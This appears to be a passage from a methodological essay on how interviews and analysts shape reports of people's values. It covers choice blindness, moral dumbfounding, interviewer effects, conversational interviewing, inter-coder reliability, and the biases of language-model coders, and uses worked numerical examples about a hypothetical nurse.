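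The concession has limits, because people don't always notice changes in their own feelings. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when they saw the word "shock", which announced an electric shock, but not when they saw snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds weren't heartbeats, as if they had concluded that snakes didn't frighten them much. Yet they reported no less fear of snakes. Either they had become less afraid without noticing, or they had become bolder while remaining just as afraid. The experiment doesn't show which, and interviewers face the same difficulty whenever what someone does doesn't match what they say about themselves.

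Nisbett and Wilson count a person's report about the causes of a judgement as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. A similar test for values would compare a nurse's predictions of her own decisions with predictions by someone who knows only that she is a nurse. If the stranger's predictions were just as accurate, interviewing the nurse would have revealed what people expect of nurses but little about her.

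### Defending the opposite view

If people know their evaluations, they should notice when someone attributes the opposite ones to them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with 160 people walking through a park. Participants rated 12 moral statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important than promoting their welfare. The rest rated issues the Swedish media were then debating, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale.

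The questionnaire was designed to secretly reverse some of the statements after participants had rated them. These statements were printed on a slip of paper on the first page, lightly glued over statements with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard to continue, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there. When they turned back to the first page, the slip stayed behind, leaving their ratings next to the reversed statements. Someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now seemed to have given a 9 to permitting it. The researcher then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain them. To prevent misunderstandings, the researcher also summed up each position in a question, such as "so you do agree that...?"

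Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. About 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then judged which side each explanation supported. More than half of participants (53%) argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, clearly enough that all three raters agreed on which side the explanation supported.

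Participants missed reversals of strong opinions too, including 31% of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. The average unnoticed reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People who said that they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than others. But participants were more likely to notice a reversal the further their rating of that particular statement was from the middle of the scale.

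Hall and colleagues consider whether people who miss a reversal never had a real attitude, but find this hard to believe of so many people on such prominent issues. Participants caught about half of the individual reversals, and some may have missed others because they trusted the paper over their memory. A sheet with one's own rating on it is good evidence of what one said a few minutes ago. Anyone who follows the news has also heard arguments for both sides of the surveillance debate and can repeat either. The study still refutes the idea that a fluent explanation confirms an answer. An interviewer who sums up the nurse's view wrongly may end up with a transcript in which she defends the mistake with good arguments.

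Psychologists call this failure to notice a switch choice blindness, and other researchers have found it for many kinds of choice. In the first experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of these switches went unnoticed at the time, and 70% even when participants had a chance to mention them afterwards. That suggests people keep better track of their moral opinions than of their taste in faces, though the methods differed. The paper also reports that children and adolescents were no better at noticing switches that concerned themselves than other switches. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* extended the method to politics.

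*Magic on the Menu* notes that the trick with the faces works better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen, so trust in the experimenter may partly explain why it works. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes evidence that people come to like the switched option more within seconds of accepting it. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of their participants would have kept their reversed opinions if nobody had told them about the trick, but they didn't test this.

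### Verdicts without reasons

People can also be certain of a moral judgement but unable to explain it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told participants about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said it was wrong. Whenever they gave a reason, such as the risk of a disabled child, the experimenter pointed out that the story ruled it out. Many eventually ran out of reasons but still condemned the act, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

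*The causal cognition of wrong doing* explains that the study also included cases meant to bring out the contrast. Haidt and his colleagues expected people to weigh the arguments calmly in the Heinz dilemma, which asks whether to steal to save a loved one's life. They expected firm refusals that nobody could justify when they offered participants a glass of juice into which they had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and when they asked them to sign away their souls after death. Haidt took dumbfounding as evidence that intuition usually produces a moral judgement and that people look for reasons afterwards.

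Others doubt that the participants lacked reasons. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reports doubts about whether people see the story as harmless. Someone may reasonably think that Julie and Mark took a terrible risk with their relationship, even if it turned out well. Such a person has a reason, but the experimenter has refused to accept it. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests instead that people struggle to give reasons because they hardly ever discuss taboos and so get no practice in justifying them. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that fits this explanation well. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without debating its arguments.

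*Stranger than Fiction* is more critical of the reasons that people do give. It treats them as confabulation, meaning sincere but poorly grounded claims, and warns that they lead people to adopt other poorly grounded beliefs. An interviewer who keeps asking "why?" could therefore do some harm.

Choice blindness is also a problem for Haidt's account. Hall and colleagues point out that if gut feelings drive moral judgements, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to the people who read them aloud. Perhaps incest provokes a strong feeling and e-mail surveillance doesn't, in which case the two lines of research concern different kinds of moral opinion. Either way, the quality of someone's reasons is a poor guide for an interviewer judging how firmly they hold a value. Hall's participants gave good reasons for views they had just rejected, while Haidt's refused to give up a view even though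 they gave no reasons for it.

### Values made by the question

Many of Slovic and Lichtenstein's gamblers preferred one bet when choosing between two and the other when setting prices. People may construct their preferences while answering, in which case even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't help them.

Such a reversal could happen with values. Suppose the nurse compares two policies for her ward, telling patients about every error or telling them only about errors that did harm. She scores each policy for honesty and for the staff time it saves. If the interviewer asks which policy is right, the word "right" draws her attention to honesty, and she gives it 70% of the weight. If he asks how many staff hours each policy is worth, she thinks more about time and gives honesty only 40%.

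| Policy | Honesty | Time saved | Total when asked which is right | Total when asked about hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell patients about every error | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Tell them only about harmful errors | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Her favourite policy changes with the question, although she is sincere both times and her scores stay the same. Someone who believes in settled values can reply that she really gives honesty a weight of 60%, and that each question biases her answer. Two answers can't settle this, but asking in more ways might. If her answers cluster around 60%, it makes sense to call that her value. If they keep changing with the wording, there is no good reason to prefer one of them.

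Consistency within a single interview is weaker evidence of a person's values than it seems. Economists use the term "coherent arbitrariness" when an accidental starting point sets the level of people's valuations and their later valuations are consistent with it. Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, credits this idea to Dan Ariely and colleagues and teaches it alongside the findings of Nisbett and Wilson. If the first question leads the nurse to rank honesty highest, her answers over the next hour may agree with that ranking.

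### Putting a value into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that stating a value helps shape it, so the statement is neither simply a report nor an invention. In a passage quoted in *Groping nervously towards the expression of inner life* (Carrigan, 2022), he contrasts this with describing a table as brown, which makes no difference to the table. He says that what people desire or hold important is often confused at first, and that putting it into words "does not leave its object unchanged". Taylor's essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* explains this by arguing that humans are self-interpreting animals. What something means to a person depends partly on how that person interprets it, so a new interpretation changes that meaning.

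Suppose the nurse has always felt uneasy when colleagues hide errors but has never tried to say why. In the interview she first calls it honesty, but that doesn't quite fit, because she tells white lies to visitors without hesitation. Then she says, "I can't bear it when patients trust us and we don't deserve it." Having put the feeling into words, she starts to notice it elsewhere, for instance when a doctor sounds more certain than he is. Her sentence described a feeling she already had and also changed it. Taylor still allows for error, since people can misinterpret themselves. The nurse can tell that "honesty" describes her unease less well than "deserved trust". If the question alone had created her value, either description should have suited her.

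Taylor's argument is philosophical, and no experiment like Hall's directly supports it. But it fits the common experience of finding out what one thinks by trying to say it.

*Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) traces Taylor's view of which desires express values to Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Someone who sees a child drowning may still want to finish an ice cream, but also wants to be someone who acts on the desire to save the child. Taylor calls it strong evaluation when people judge their desires by their worth rather than by their strength or convenience. On this account, a nurse who is ashamed of being tempted to hide an error values honesty, even if she sometimes gives in.

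### Endorsement as a standard

If an interview can change the value it records, matching what the person held beforehand can't be the only standard for an accurate report. One alternative is reflective endorsement, which the nurse's statement meets if she still stands by it after thinking about what it implies and what she would have to give up for it. A stricter version requires her to stand by it when asked again weeks later, away from the interviewer and the mood of the conversation.

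The standard catches several errors. If the nurse said "kindness" because she was tired, or agreed with a summary to be polite, she will probably not repeat it a month later. It misses an error that she makes every time, such as a flattering picture of herself that she never questions. It can also reject a true report if she has changed her mind in the meantime.

Suggestion is harder to detect. Suppose one nurse arrives at "deserved trust" on her own. The interviewer asks another nurse, "So it's really about deserving patients' trust?", and she agrees and thinks of a story that fits. Both stand by the statement a month later, even though the first has discovered something about herself and the second may only have adopted the interviewer's idea, so their later agreement doesn't distinguish the two cases.

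Asking the second nurse whether she thought so before the interview may not help. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. People in a control group remembered their earlier opinions easily. A nurse who has adopted an interviewer's idea may therefore sincerely say that she has always thought so.

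How the researcher asks again can make the standard stricter. Hall's participants defended false records of their own opinions, so the second interview should begin with an open question rather than the old statement. Afterwards, the researcher can tell the nurse that the phrase came from the interviewer and ask whether she wants to keep it. She can decide whether she stands by the phrase even if she can't judge how much it influenced her.

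If a nurse endorses a value that she may have picked up from the interview, it is reasonable to call the value hers. People take many of their values from parents, teachers and friends, and we still consider those values their own. But her endorsement doesn't show that she held the value before the interview. This isn't a problem for a researcher who wants to know what she values now, but it is a serious one for a researcher studying what nurses in general value, since most of them will never have had the conversation.

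An experiment could measure the effect of suggestion on a group. Suppose interviewers talk to 200 nurses and, at random, sum up half the conversations as about patients' trust and half as about loyalty to colleagues. A month later, 70 of the 100 nurses in the first group put trust above loyalty, but only 50 of the 100 in the second do. With random assignment, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large between groups of this size, so the summaries must have shifted some of the answers for at least a month. A third group given no summary would show whether the first summary had raised the share choosing trust or the second had lowered it. The researcher still couldn't tell which nurses' answers had shifted, because all of them would stand by what they said.

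## How do interviewers change the answers?

In the imagined experiment with 200 nurses, interviewers shifted answers with a single summary. Interviewers can also shift answers before they have asked anything, because people react to who is asking. Survey researchers use the term "interviewer effect" for any change in answers caused by who the interviewer is or how they behave. A nurse might stress honesty because her interviewer is a senior doctor, because he plainly expects nurses to be honest, or because he asked, "And honesty matters to you, doesn't it?" The effects of identity, expectation and questioning often occur together, but researchers need different kinds of evidence to establish each one.

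### Who is asking

Religious dress is a useful test because interviewees can infer something about the interviewer's values from it. Blaydes and Gillum (2013), in *Religiosity-of-Interviewer Effects*, studied about 1,200 women in Greater Cairo, some of whom spoke to an interviewer in a headscarf and some to one without. When the interviewer wore a headscarf, Muslim women described themselves as more religious and more attached to Islamic cultural norms, while women from Egypt's Coptic Christian minority described themselves as less devout. The effects were largest among younger, poorer and less educated women.

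Blaydes and Gillum attribute this to impression management. A reputation for piety can bring social and economic benefits in Egypt, while Christians may not want to seem at odds with the Muslim majority. This fits Stocké's finding that people adjust their answers towards what they think the listener finds acceptable. But the comparison doesn't show which answers were closer to the truth, because a devout Muslim woman may also play down her piety to a bareheaded interviewer whom she takes to be secular.

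Interviewers can also affect results by influencing who agrees to talk. In telephone polls during the 2008 US presidential campaign, black interviewers recorded more intended votes for Barack Obama than white interviewers did. Respondents may have guessed the interviewer's race and adjusted their answers, but black interviewers may also have persuaded more black people to take part. Suppose that 95% of black respondents and 45% of white respondents support Obama and say so to any interviewer. If 20% of the people whom black interviewers recruit are black, those interviewers will record 55% support. If the figure for white interviewers is 10%, they will record 50%. This creates a five-point gap without anyone changing an answer. Giving interviewers random telephone numbers doesn't prevent this, because people decide whether to take part after hearing the interviewer's voice.

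A wish to please can't easily explain every effect of an interviewer's race. The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver found that black Americans answered fewer factual questions about politics correctly when the interviewer was white. A common explanation is stereotype threat, which means that people perform worse when they worry about confirming a low opinion of their group. If that is right, an interviewer's identity can affect what people are able to say as well as what they are willing to say.

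*The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* (Harling, Chanda and colleagues, 2019) describes two theories that lead to different predictions about the effect of choosing interviewers who resemble the interviewees. According to social distance theory, people are more at ease with someone like themselves and therefore more honest. According to social desirability theory, they say what they believe the interviewer thinks or wants to hear. A nurse may find it easier to admit a hidden error to another nurse, but may also feel more pressure to say that she would never report a colleague.

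Harling and colleagues analysed interviews with 965 women in three Zambian towns. The researchers had randomly assigned the women, in small groups, to 16 interviewers. Among women who reported sexual abuse in the past year, an estimated 84% of those interviewed by a woman said that a client had abused them, compared with 42% of those interviewed by a man. For physical abuse, the figures were 79% and 37%. It seems more likely that women withheld these experiences from men than that they invented them for women, although there was no outside record to check. On most other topics, the interviewer's gender made no clear difference.

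### What the interviewer expects

In 1929 the sociologist Stuart Rice described interviews with destitute men about how they had become poor. An interviewer who supported prohibition tended to record drink as the cause, while a socialist interviewer tended to record industrial conditions. Rice called the bias contagious because the men's own explanations also tended to match their interviewer's views.

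Interviewers could change the answers without being dishonest, even if they recorded only things people really said. Suppose a man lost his job, began to drink and then lost his room. An interviewer who believes that drink ruins people will ask more about the drinking, and the man will spend most of the interview talking about it. When the interviewer has to write down one cause, drink will seem the obvious choice. An interviewer who blames the factory owners will ask about the job instead, and will probably record its loss as the cause.

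Rice compared individual interviewers, so his evidence can't separate the effect of their convictions from that of their age, manner or other differences. More recent research on religion supports his conclusion. *Do I Look and Sound Religious?* reports that interviewers' own religious attitudes affected the attitudes respondents expressed, regardless of whether female interviewers wore a veil. For several questions, the interviewers' attitudes explained a substantial part of the differences in the answers they received. The effect was no stronger among veiled interviewers, which suggests that respondents didn't rely only on dress to tell what the interviewer believed. How the interviewers' attitudes reached respondents remains unclear.

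Interviewees also form expectations about the study from cues, which the psychiatrist Martin Orne named "demand characteristics" in the 1960s. Orne thought that many participants want to be good subjects and help the research succeed, so they behave as they think the hypothesis requires.

Interviewees who guess a study's hypothesis may try to help confirm it. This differs from wanting to look good, and can even make them look worse. If the information sheet is headed "Why staff hide errors", a helpful nurse may search her memory for something she hid and exaggerate its importance. If the heading is "Honesty in nursing", she may present a dosing error as a story about honesty. An interviewer who doesn't know the hypothesis can't give it away, but the nurse can still infer it from the heading, the order of the questions or the topics he keeps returning to.

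### How the interviewer asks

Suppose the nurse says of her dosing error, "I was scared someone would find out, and I wanted to be honest with the family." She has mentioned fear and honesty, and hasn't said which mattered more. The interviewer could respond in either of these ways:

| Moment | Offers her a value | Leaves it to her |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "So honesty was what counted for you?" | "What mattered most to you at that point?" |
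| Nod | Nods when she talks about honesty, looks at his notes when she talks about fear | Listens in the same way to both |
| Summary | "You put honesty above your own safety, then." | "You mentioned being scared and being honest. How do those fit together?" |

A leading probe suggests its own answer. In the middle column, the nurse never has to name a value. She can say "yes" to the probe, keep talking about whatever the interviewer nodded at, and leave the summary uncorrected. The transcript will then contain a clear statement that she puts honesty above her own safety, but the interviewer supplied that ranking. The nod is the hardest of the three to detect later because an ordinary transcript doesn't record it.

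Even the questions in the right-hand column influence the answers somewhat. "What mattered most?" implies that something did, and the last question prompts the interviewee to look for a connection between fear and honesty that she may never have considered. But she can't just answer "yes" to these questions, so she has to supply the answer herself.

Leading questions work partly because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The psychologist Douglas Jackson demonstrated this with a questionnaire designed to measure authoritarian attitudes. He wrote a second version in which every statement had the opposite meaning, and gave both versions to the same people. Someone who agrees with a statement should reject its opposite, so scores on the two versions should have been negatively correlated, but the correlation was strongly positive.

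Researchers explain acquiescence in several ways. People may agree to be polite, to defer to someone who seems to have authority, or to avoid the effort of thinking of a reason to disagree. In an interview, deference would make the nurse more likely to accept a summary from a senior doctor than from a student, while saving effort would make her more likely to accept anyone's summary at the end of a long shift.

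By one estimate, 10% to 20% of people acquiesce in surveys. Suppose that 15% of nurses accept any summary the interviewer offers, and that the rest answer truthfully and are evenly split between putting patients' trust first and putting loyalty to colleagues first. If the interviewer suggests trust, 57.5% will say that trust comes first (15% plus half of the other 85%). If he suggests loyalty, only 42.5% will. The 15-point gap equals the share who agree with anything, so researchers could estimate that share by suggesting opposite answers to similar groups. The calculation leaves out nurses whom the summary actually persuades, who would widen the gap.

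### How much precision interviewers cost

If interviewers differ in how they influence answers, answers given to the same interviewer resemble one another more than answers given to different interviewers. Each new interview by the same person therefore adds less information than an independent one would.

Let *m* be the number of interviews that each interviewer conducts, and let ρ (rho) be the share of the variance in answers that is due to differences between interviewers. This share is also the correlation between two answers given to the same interviewer. If a single answer has variance σ², the sum of *m* independent answers has variance *m*σ². When the answers are correlated, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρσ², which makes the total *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The variance of the average grows by the same factor:

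loss of precision = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

According to Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, ρ ranges from 0.001 to 0.2 or more in surveys, with median values typically below 0.02. Even a ρ of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance when each interviewer conducts 50 interviews, because the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The standard error then grows by about 40%, and 1,000 interviews provide only as much information as about 505 independent ones (1,000/1.98).

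The next table shows how many independent interviews 1,000 real ones are worth under different conditions.

| Interviewers | Interviews each | Worth if ρ = 0.02 | Worth if ρ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 847 | 426 |
| 20 | 50 | 505 | 120 |
| 5 | 200 | 201 | 32 |

Hiring more interviewers helps more than giving each one more interviews. As the number of interviews per interviewer (*m*) grows, the study's effective sample size approaches the number of interviewers divided by ρ, the correlation between answers collected by the same interviewer. With five interviewers and a ρ of 0.02, the effective sample size cannot exceed 250 independent interviews, even if each interviewer talks to thousands of people.

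The right-hand column is plausible. In the Zambian study, interviewers accounted for more than 15% of the variance on most topics. The share was only 0.2% for whether a woman had ever been tested for sexually transmitted infections, but 34.5% for a scale of self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to cope with difficulties). Male and female interviewers did not get clearly different answers on that scale, so the variation came mostly from individual interviewers, not their gender. Questions about values are probably more like the self-efficacy scale than the question about a medical test, since they ask people to judge themselves. But the women in this study were stigmatised and the questions were sensitive, so ρ may be much lower among nurses.

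A low ρ doesn't rule out bias, because it measures only how much interviewers differ from one another. If all twenty interviewers nod whenever a nurse mentions honesty, ρ may be close to zero even though every answer is too high. Olson and colleagues note that interviewers' personal characteristics can also bias answers when ρ is small. The same problem arises when one AI interviewer conducts every interview.

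### The same words or the same meaning

Survey organisations try to limit interviewer effects mainly through standardisation. Interviewers read each question exactly as written and follow up only with neutral probes, such as repeating the question. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer replies with something like "please answer according to your understanding of this term", an example from *Quantitative conversations*. These rules give interviewers little chance to suggest an answer and ensure that every respondent hears the same question.

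Respondents may understand a question differently even when every interviewer reads it in the same words. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, imagine asking someone who babysits for several families whether she has more than one job. The US government survey that asks this question counts her babysitting as a single job, but a strictly standardised interviewer can't tell her so. She has to guess, and another babysitter may guess differently. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) argue that fixed wording may therefore make people's interpretations less uniform.

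Conrad and Schober's *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* reports a laboratory experiment in which 22 professional interviewers telephoned paid volunteers and asked them 12 questions from government surveys. The volunteers answered about situations the researchers had invented, so the researchers knew the correct answers. One question asked how many half bathrooms a house had. On some floor plans the room in question had a toilet and a sink, which made the answer obvious. On others it had only one fixture, and respondents could not know that the official definition requires two. Half of the interviewers used strictly standardised technique. The other half also read each question as written, but could then explain it however they liked.

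| How the question fitted the situation | Correct answers, standardised | Correct answers, free to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 97% | 98% |
| In a complicated way | 28% | 87% |

Interviewers rarely misled people, although opponents of flexible interviewing fear that they will. When interviewers explained something, they gave wrong information about 7% of the time, and respondents still answered correctly in more than half of those cases. The extra time was a bigger drawback, since the median interview took 11.5 minutes instead of 3.4. The researchers had also encouraged respondents in the flexible interviews to ask for help, so the gain in accuracy may not be due to the interviewers alone. But in the complicated cases, interviewers gave more than half of their explanations without being asked.

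Half of the laboratory questions were deliberately awkward, and questions about people's real lives might be simpler to answer. Conrad and Schober therefore had interviewers telephone 227 people from a national sample twice, about a week apart, to ask ten questions about their own homes and purchases. The first interview was standardised for everyone, and the second was flexible for a randomly chosen half. People in the flexible group changed their answers more often, and the purchases they listed fitted the official definitions better. Ordinary people evidently misunderstand such questions often enough to matter, even though the agencies had tested the questions beforehand.

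Interviewers who are free to explain questions could differ more from one another, which would raise ρ. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, tested this in a national face-to-face survey and found that interviewers generally differed no more in flexible interviews than in standardised ones. There is therefore a strong case for letting interviewers explain factual questions when the facts are complicated and the survey has enough time.

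The case for letting interviewers explain terms is weaker when the questions are about values. A bathroom has an official definition, so explaining it brings the respondent closer to the right answer. There is no official definition of honesty, and the researcher is partly trying to find out what a nurse means by it. If she asks, "Do you mean honesty with patients or with managers?", the interviewer can say "with patients" without telling her how much honesty should matter. If he adds that honesty means telling patients about every error, he rules out her view that a harmless error is sometimes better left unmentioned. It seems reasonable to standardise the situation under discussion and let the nurse decide what the moral terms mean. That makes her answer easier to interpret, but a study that compares hundreds of nurses will also need a common definition at some point.

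Fixed wording may also make it harder to build rapport. *Quantitative conversations* notes that Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione, leading advocates of standardisation, raised this concern themselves. The sociologist Rao observes that qualitative researchers often regard rapport as essential for good data. But people may be especially reluctant to disappoint an interviewer they like, so rapport doesn't prove that their answers are honest.

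Baseler and Chen (2026), in *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, tested whether familiarity with an interviewer changes people's answers. They randomly assigned small business owners in Uganda to an interviewer who had surveyed them before or a new one, and to a telephone or in-person interview. Neither familiarity nor the interview format made much difference to most outcomes, but there was a significant effect on how often people gave socially desirable answers. A previous meeting is a weak form of rapport, so the result provides little evidence about long, intimate conversations.

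### The interview as a joint product

Both sides of the standardisation dispute assume that there is a correct answer and disagree about how to get it. In *The Active Interview* (1995), the sociologists James Holstein and Jaber Gubrium reject the idea that interviewees hold ready-made answers that a careful interviewer can collect unchanged. They hold that interviewer and interviewee produce the answers together in every interview, including a standardised one, where even a neutral probe or a silence contributes to the answer. On this view, researchers can't remove the interviewer's influence and should instead describe it, by analysing how the conversation produced an answer as well as what the answer was.

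Holstein and Gubrium's approach suits cases in which the interview helps to form the value. When the nurse tries "honesty", finds that it doesn't fit and arrives at "deserved trust", a researcher who reports only the final phrase leaves out most of what happened. The full exchange shows which words she rejected, what the interviewer offered her and whether she was speaking as a nurse, a colleague or a former patient. Researchers can use this approach to study how people make sense of their values in conversation and what resources they use to do it.

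Describing each conversation in detail can't by itself show how many nurses put trust above loyalty, or whether nurses differ from doctors. If male interviewers talked to the doctors and female ones to the nurses, any difference in the answers might come from the interviewers rather than the professions. The approach also can't show what would have happened if the interviewer had behaved differently. A transcript may show that a nurse chose honesty just after a leading question, but she might have chosen it anyway.

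The comparison is possible even if, as Holstein and Gubrium could reply, no answer is untouched by the interviewer. In an experiment like the one with the 200 nurses, interviewer and interviewee produce the answers together in both kinds of interview, and researchers can still measure how far the answers differ. If the difference is small, that particular influence mattered little on average, however prominent it looks in the transcripts.

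## How do analysts change the findings?

After the interviews, an analyst turns many hours of talk into a claim such as "nurses put honesty above their own safety". In most studies, the analyst selects passages, codes them (sorts them into categories), groups the codes into themes and chooses quotations. Two careful analysts can draw different claims from the same transcript.

### From transcript to claim

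Suppose the nurse says of her dosing error, "I was scared someone would find out, and I wanted to be honest with the family. We were two short that night." An analyst who studies moral values may drop the last sentence as background. An analyst who thinks errors come from overwork will keep it, because she thinks it explains the rest.

An analyst can also select evidence badly without having any theory. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot chatbot the data from five published health studies and asked it for themes. Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets were 150 pages or longer.

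When analysts code interviews, they decide what counts as a value. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts described their hopes for their eldest child. The team adapted a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, coding concrete goals as "ambition" and intangible ones, such as living with dignity, as "aspiration". Wanting a child to become a doctor was therefore an ambition, yet the instructions for one of the aspiration codes, "religious aspirations", included wanting a child to work in an Islamic bank. A mother who wants her daughter to become a doctor in order to serve the poor is arguably expressing a value too.

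The analyst then groups codes into themes. "Fear of discovery" and "honesty with families" could both go under "moral courage" or under "a culture of blame", depending on whether the analyst is more interested in nurses' characters or in how hospitals treat them. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, a 2026 study of health services, found a similar difference between its human analysts, who emphasised how people dealt with one another, and a language model, which emphasised structures and processes.

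A value can even appear or disappear during analysis. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) used a language model to reanalyse interviews about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. One resulting theme was "honesty and openness in parenting", which De Paoli did not match to any of the themes the original researchers had published. They may have covered the same material under another heading, but a reader looking for parents' values would learn about honesty from only one of the two analyses.

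Finally, the analyst picks quotations. She can quote the nurse accurately as saying "I wanted to be honest with the family" and leave out the fear. Some published quotations are also inaccurate. When Jowsey, Stapleton and their colleagues checked the five published papers against the data, on average 79% of a paper's quotations were word for word, 6% were altered and 15% were missing from the data. One dataset contained only 15 of the study's 54 interviews, so some of the missing quotations may be genuine. For Copilot, an average of 58% of quotations were invented.

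### When coders agree

To check the coding, researchers often have two people code the same passages separately. The degree to which they agree is called inter-coder reliability. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 passages expresses honesty as a value:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

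They agree on 85 passages, but they would agree on many even if they coded at random. Since A says yes to 30% and B to 25%, chance alone would make both say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of passages and both say no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, or 60% altogether. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining 40% that the coders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

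A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers often accept a kappa above about 0.6. Kappa is most useful for values that rarely appear, where raw agreement can be high even if the coders seldom find the value in the same passages. If coder A finds a value in five of 100 passages and coder B finds it in six, but they share only one of these passages, they agree on 91 of the 100 but have a kappa of only 0.13.

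Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy. Suppose ten of the 65 passages that both coders rejected do express honesty, in sentences such as "I can't bear it when patients trust us and we don't deserve it." Both coders missed them because they were looking for talk about telling the truth. Kappa would still be 0.625, because it is calculated only from the coders' decisions, whether or not they are correct. Coders usually train together and discuss hard cases until they settle on a rule, which makes them more consistent but can pass one coder's mistake to the other.

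In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes that coders share. Three trained people and five language models applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI tool. An education researcher then compared pairs of codings of the same message without knowing who had produced them. The human coders agreed with one another about as well on a code for English language skills as they did overall. But the researcher preferred the coding that included this code 30% of the time when only a human had applied it, and 61% of the time when only a model had.

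Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared too narrow an idea of the code. That explains the passages the coders missed, but not why the expert rejected so many of the passages they included. Their idea of the code may instead have differed from hers. The evidence comes from one expert, and another might have sided with the coders. Two of the researchers work for a company called Colleague AI. Still, the result shows that agreement among trained coders doesn't guarantee that an independent expert will agree with them.

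Machines can be even more consistent. When four of the models coded the messages a second time, their agreement with their first attempts ranged from a kappa of 0.87 to 0.995. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will also score very well on this test.

### Errors that differ between groups

Suppose 30% of nurses and 30% of doctors hold a certain value. The coder detects it in 90% of the nurses who hold it but only 70% of the doctors, perhaps because doctors use technical words such as "disclosure". In both groups, the coder also wrongly attributes the value to 5% of the people who don't hold it. The recorded shares are:

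nurses: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%

doctors: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 24.5%

The study will report a six-point difference between nurses and doctors that doesn't exist. The problem is hard to notice from the coder's overall accuracy, which is 93.5% for nurses and 87.5% for doctors. As with any bias, more interviews only make the false result look more certain, because the standard error of the difference falls from about six points with 100 people in each group to about two with 1,000. There would be no false difference if the coder's detection rates were the same for both groups.

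*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to illustrate how little accuracy matters compared with the pattern of errors. The simulation had 10,000 patients, half of whom took a new drug, and three coders who looked for a side effect in the patients' records. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the statistical model.

| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
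| Makes mistakes at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in patients who didn't | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Of the three coders, the least accurate one came closest to the true effect. That coder's random mistakes made the effect look weaker, but the other two, who were almost equally accurate, distorted it more and in opposite directions.

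### Language models as coders

Ashwin and colleagues found that language models make errors of this kind with real interviews. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews about parents' hopes. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 a definition of each code with worked examples, then compared the models' codes with the sociologists'. They also trained much simpler statistical models on part of the sociologists' coding.

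The language models applied most codes too often, and they overused some much more than others. Parents expressed secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones according to the sociologists' coding, but about 3 times as often according to GPT-3.5's. A researcher who relied on GPT-3.5 would have concluded that these parents were far more secular in their values than the sociologists thought.

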